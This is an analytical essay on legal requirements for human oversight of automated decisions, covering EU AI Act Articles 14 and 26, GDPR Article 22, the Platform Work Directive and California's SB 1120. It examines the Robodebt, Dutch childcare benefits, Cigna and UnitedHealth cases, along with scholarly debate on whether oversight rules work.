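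Under *Article 14* in the European Commission's consolidated text, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, spot malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely. *Article 26* requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Deployers must also monitor the system, suspend its use if they have reason to think it poses a risk, keep its logs for at least six months, and inform workers before using it on them.

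Much of this matches Sterz and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight, since authority gives an overseer causal power and training gives epistemic access. But neither article specifies how much time an overseer should have for each case. "Necessary support" could include time, but deployers remain free to organise their own resources, so regulators or courts may have to settle the point. *Better together* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) also criticises the lack of provisions on how organisations should arrange oversight and how long it should last. *Automation bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. For example, a provider can warn a bank's officers about the bias, but only the bank can decide how much time they get for each file.

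The stated aim of Article 14 is to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, so it protects professional autonomy only where doing so serves that aim. A bank could probably comply while leaving its loan officers no discretion, as long as a separate team could check and reverse the model's decisions.

Neither article applies yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but in July the European Union postponed them, without changing their wording, through amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. One reason for the delay was that standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that providers can follow to show compliance. By October 2026 they had published only one, on quality management, according to the European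 Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline.

Systems already in use on those dates must comply only if their design later changes significantly, although public authorities must make theirs comply by 2 August 2030. A private bank could therefore introduce a credit model in November 2027 and use it for years without meeting either article. The amendments also changed the duty to teach staff about AI, which already applies. Employers must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

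Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Companies may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract, the person explicitly consents or a law allows it. In the first two cases, the person can demand human intervention and contest the decision. Because the article covers only decisions based "solely" on automation, a company has a reason to add a person to the process even if that person changes nothing. European data-protection authorities have therefore issued guidelines saying that human review must be more than a token gesture and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

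The EU's Platform Work Directive covers people who work through apps, such as drivers and couriers. Only a human may decide to suspend or close a worker's account. Workers can ask for a review of such a decision, and the platform must reply within two weeks. The people who oversee the software must have the authority to override it, and platforms may not dismiss or discipline them for doing their job. Article 26 of the AI Act gives overseers no such protection, though a union could negotiate it in a contract. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, so there is little experience of it yet.

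California's Physicians Make Decisions Act (SB 1120) bars health insurers from letting software deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A physician or another competent professional must decide, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The law sets no minimum time for the review.

| Rule | Decisions covered | Main duty of human review | Date |
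|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Fully automated decisions with serious effects on a person | Human intervention on request, in many cases | Since May 2018 |
| California's SB 1120 | Health insurers' decisions on medical necessity | A qualified professional decides | Since January 2025 |
| Platform Work Directive | Decisions about people who work through platforms | A human decides on suspensions and dismissals | National laws due by 2 December 2026 |
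| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Decisions that use high-risk AI | Trained overseers can reverse outputs and stop the system | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

### How courts test whether a person was involved

A lender refused a loan to a woman in Germany after the credit agency SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced the score and that the lender had made the decision. In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The judges wanted to close a gap in which the agency would not count as the decision maker and the lender could not explain the score.

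The ruling makes adherence rates legally significant, but the Court did not say what rate would be too high. To prove that its officers really make the decisions, a bank with a high rate would need evidence of what they looked at and what happened when they disagreed.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal demanded evidence of this kind in April 2023, in cases brought by drivers for Uber and Ola. Uber had closed drivers' accounts for alleged fraud and said its risk team had reviewed the cases. In 2021 a lower court had accepted this, partly because two employees had to agree on each closure. The appeal court found that, for some drivers, the human involvement was little more than symbolic. Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge the reviewers had, and the drivers had no chance to give their side. In the Ola case, the court also applied Article 22 to the company's fraud scores.

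The lower court had looked at whether people took part in the decisions, while the appeal court looked at what those people knew and how they reached their conclusions. It is harder for a company to pass the appeal court's test just by having another employee sign off. The drivers won but did not immediately get an explanation. In October 2023 an Amsterdam court found Uber had not complied with the ruling for two of them and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties.

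In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice ruled on what such an explanation must contain. A phone company had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of how the system had actually used her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. If the company claims the details are trade secrets, it must show them to a court or regulator, which decides what she may see. Where Article 22 applies, a bank therefore cannot satisfy a customer's request with a plausible but invented reason like those of the German loan consultants.

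These cases concern whether a human took part in a decision and whether the person affected got an explanation. They don't establish whether human review made the decisions better. A reviewer could satisfy the Amsterdam judges and still add more errors than she corrects, like the loan officer in the earlier example.

### Robodebt in Australia

Robodebt used simple automation, not AI. From 2015 the Australian government compared tax records with welfare payments to find people it had overpaid. The tax records showed income for the whole year, but entitlement depended on income in each fortnight, so the scheme divided the annual figure by 26. For example, a student might earn A$26,000 in six months of full-time work, then claim benefits for six months while earning nothing. Averaging would give her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, so she would appear to have hidden A$13,000 while on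 benefits. If she could not disprove this with old payslips, she could receive a debt notice.

The government wrongly claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people, according to the Federal Court judgment that approved a settlement in 2021. A Royal Commission led by the former judge Catherine Holmes then investigated how this happened. It could compel witnesses to testify and officials to hand over documents, so its July 2023 report gives an unusually full account of who knew what.

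Before 2016, compliance officers investigated mismatches themselves and could ask employers for payroll records. From 2016 an online system did most of this work, and people who did not respond could receive a debt that no officer had examined. Some staff objected. Colleen Taylor, an experienced compliance officer, wrote to the head of her department in 2017 about the errors she was seeing. She knew enough to oversee the system but had no power to stop it, and the scheme continued.

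Restoring officers' old role would not have been enough. In the scheme's first year, staff applied averaging by hand and produced debts with the same flaw. Even an officer who followed the instructions perfectly would have demanded money that people did not owe. It was the job of lawyers, senior officials and ministers to reject the rule itself.

Government lawyers warned in late 2014, before ministers approved the scheme, that averaging was inconsistent with the law. An early briefing to the responsible minister, Scott Morrison, mentioned that the scheme would need new legislation, but the proposal that later went to Cabinet indicated that it would not. Holmes found that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the advice had changed. Morrison rejects this finding. Holmes also found that Kathryn Campbell, who headed the department that ran the scheme, did nothing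 of substance when she encountered information that exposed its illegality. The scheme was supposed to save more than A$1 billion, which gave officials a strong reason not to reopen the question of its legality. In 2018 an outside law firm advised that averaging could not support the debts, but officials left the advice as a draft.

External review helped individuals but did not correct the scheme as a whole. From 2017, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal ruled that averaging did not prove that a person owed a debt. The department did not appeal these rulings, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other people with similar debts had no way to learn of them. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, when a Federal Court case was about to test it in public.

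In the earlier bank example, summaries left out the officers' doubts, so the doubts did not reach the board. In Robodebt, oversight at senior levels failed in a different way, because people with the power to act received clear written warnings and did not act on them.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of misusing childcare benefits, and many had to repay everything they had received. Unlike Robodebt, the affair involved a risk model that learned from data. From 2013 the model scored applications, and officials manually reviewed those with the highest scores. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the officials received no information about why an application had scored highly.

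An official could therefore not tell whether the model's result was due to a missing document or to the parent's nationality. Either was possible because one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant was Dutch. The Dutch data-protection authority found in 2020 that using this indicator was unlawful and discriminatory, and in 2021 it fined the tax authority €2.75 million for this and related violations.

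Telling officials the reasons for particular scores would have helped them question those scores, but it might not have revealed the discrimination. Suppose 10% of families in each of two groups of 1,000 make a small mistake on their forms. If officials check 5% of one group and 20% of the other, they will find about five mistakes in the first and 20 in the second. Every finding would be correct, and only somebody who compared the groups would notice that the second received four times as many repayment demands.

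The model also accounts for only part of the harm. Some of the worst-treated parents came under suspicion because investigators suspected their childminding agency, whether or not the model had flagged them. Under the strict interpretation of the law at the time, a family could also lose the whole year's benefit for a minor error, such as not paying part of its own contribution. Even an accurate model would therefore have led to this penalty for some families.

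People at higher levels could have changed this. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a senior legal adviser at the benefits office, wrote in a memo that the office had treated one group of parents wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow her advice, and parliament did not see the memo until 2020. The highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing repayments until October 2019, so officials who were told to apply them could point to its rulings. In its December 2020 report, a parliamentary committee blamed the tax authority, ministers, the courts and parliament itself, which had passed the law. The government resigned in January 2021.

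Unlike Allegheny County's call screeners, the Dutch officials started with a file the system had already marked as suspicious, and the law gave them little room to treat an honest mistake leniently. Giving officials more discretion over penalties would probably have protected families better than giving them more information about the score.

### US health insurers

The evidence on American insurers is less settled, because much of it comes from journalists and from lawsuits that have not reached trial.

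In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx, a system that the insurer Cigna used to check claims after treatment. PxDx compared each claim with a list of tests and procedures that Cigna considered appropriate for the patient's diagnosis. If the treatment was not on the list, the claim went to a company doctor, who could reject many claims at once without opening the patients' files. Internal documents showed that doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

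Cigna says that PxDx is a simple sorting tool that does not use AI, speeds up payment for routine procedures, and does not deny anyone care because the treatment has already taken place. If the reported times are right, however, the doctors cannot have exercised medical judgement in each case. Whoever wrote the list had the real authority over claims that the doctors formally decided. The executives who approved bulk rejection were in the best position to stop it. A lawsuit over PxDx was still in progress in September 2026, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026), a newsletter article critical of insurers.

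UnitedHealth's nH Predict software, the subject of a lawsuit, estimates how long a patient will need care, for example in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. It does this by comparing the patient with a database of about six million others. The first named plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

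The plaintiffs allege that nH Predict replaced the doctors who were supposed to decide. UnitedHealth denies this. In its *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), the company says about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve care but cannot deny it. It says they refer doubtful cases to about 122 physicians, who review the patient's clinical information and decide. Becker’s reported in *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* that a spokesperson called the tool a guide for planning care.

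Even if this description is accurate, the tool could influence decisions through the coordinators. The health news site STAT reported that internal documents set clinical staff a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted days, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*. Potter adds that staff who missed the target risked discipline. If the goal applied to each patient, a prediction of 20 days would have left a coordinator less than five hours' leeway. If it applied to the average across a coordinator's patients, she could have let one patient stay longer only by shortening others' stays. Either version would have discouraged her from approving more care, and a physician would have seen the case only after she had declined to extend it.

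The often-repeated 90% error rate for nH Predict comes from the plaintiffs' allegation, not a finding, that about 90% of appealed denials were overturned, while only about 0.2% of patients appealed. At those rates, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals. The other 99,800 denials could be almost all right or almost all wrong, so nobody can calculate the true error rate from these figures. It is likely to be below 90%, because patients with strong cases probably appeal more often.

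*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), from the US District Court for the District of Minnesota, cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth, the company behind the tool, in 2019. The increase is well documented, but UnitedHealth adopted the software and naviHealth's review service together, so the figures don't show how much of the increase came from the software's predictions and how much from stricter review.

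The court has not ruled on whether nH Predict made the decisions. It dismissed several claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but allowed claims for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith. UnitedHealth said in its insurance documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide on claims, so the case depends on whether they did. The company's promise of human review may therefore bind it where state law cannot. In *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), the patients argue that part of their premiums paid for this review.

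The March 2026 order should produce much better evidence about oversight. UnitedHealth must hand over documents since November 2017 on the pay, performance reviews and discipline of the coordinators and physicians. It must also disclose who sat on its internal AI Review Board and what the board did about nH Predict, but it does not have to disclose the software's source code. These records could show whether staff felt free to depart from the prediction and whether anyone higher up asked how often they did. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Magistrate Judge Elkins, 2026) gives the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to seek class-action status and sets an approximate trial-ready date of 6 December 2027.

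### What failures cannot show

Inquiries and lawsuits begin because something has gone wrong, so they cannot show how often human oversight works. When a credit officer stops a faulty refusal or a committee rejects a bad system, usually nobody is harmed, so there is no complaint or court ruling to record it. Regulators could learn more about ordinary oversight by inspecting a random sample of systems.

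Studying failures alone also cannot establish what caused them. In both Australia and the Netherlands, senior people disregarded a lawyer's warning. This may well have contributed to the failures, but organisations whose systems work properly may disregard warnings just as often, because some warnings are mistaken. To find out, researchers would have to compare how organisations with good and bad outcomes treated similar warnings. Investigators who know in hindsight which memo was right can also easily overestimate how much it stood out at the time.

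Robodebt is only one case, but it is well documented and is enough to disprove the claim that leaders will always stop a harmful system once a warning reaches them.

### Whether oversight rules do more harm than good

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, the legal scholar and data scientist Ben Green surveys 41 such policies and argues that they can make matters worse. He argues that people are mostly unable to do the checking the policies expect of them, and that the policies legitimise flawed systems because an agency can answer objections to an algorithm by pointing to the human who has the final say. The agency and the vendor then escape responsibility for their choices, while the front-line worker takes the blame, a position known as the moral crumple zone.

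The cases fit parts of this argument. Uber defended its decisions by pointing to human reviewers, but the appeal court found that their role was barely more than symbolic for some drivers. Cigna's doctors signed denials they had no time to consider. Robodebt fits less well, because the government removed most human checks and defended the scheme anyway. None of the cases shows what Green's second criticism implies, that an organisation would have abandoned its system if it could not have pointed to a human reviewer.

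In *Human Oversight Done Right*, a policy brief on the draft AI Act, Walter (2023) replies that lawmakers should require proof that oversight works instead of abandoning it, and cites the Allegheny County screeners as evidence that it can work. Walter proposes that, before using a high-risk system, an organisation should compare outcomes with human intervention to those the system would have produced alone, and test whether feedback on past decisions improves the overseers' work. In an experiment Walter helped to run, explaining a biased algorithm helped more participants recognise the bias but did not improve their decisions on average, while feedback improved both. If a test showed that people did not prevent harm, the organisation could not rely on them as a safeguard.

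Green and Walter are closer than Walter suggests in presenting Green as wanting to abandon human oversight altogether. Green would let an agency use human oversight if it had evidence that the particular arrangement worked. He would also require the agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to submit its reasons to public review before adopting the algorithm. They differ mainly over what follows if the evidence shows that oversight works. For Walter this answers the main objection, while for Green the public could still reject the system.

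Article 14, as adopted, requires that people can oversee a system "effectively" but does not require a test of whether they do. The European Commission's own experiment with HR and banking staff shows that such tests are feasible and that human oversight can fail them. The technical standards are unfinished and could still specify how to run a test. Without a required test, a provider may be able to comply by supplying a stop button, a manual and a warning about automation bias.

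A test would also need an independent standard for a correct decision. If the Australian government had tested Robodebt by checking whether officers applied income averaging accurately, the officers could have scored 100% even if the debts were wrong. A useful test would have checked the officers' debt figures against people's actual fortnightly payslips, and whether officers could stop a case when the rule gave the wrong figure.
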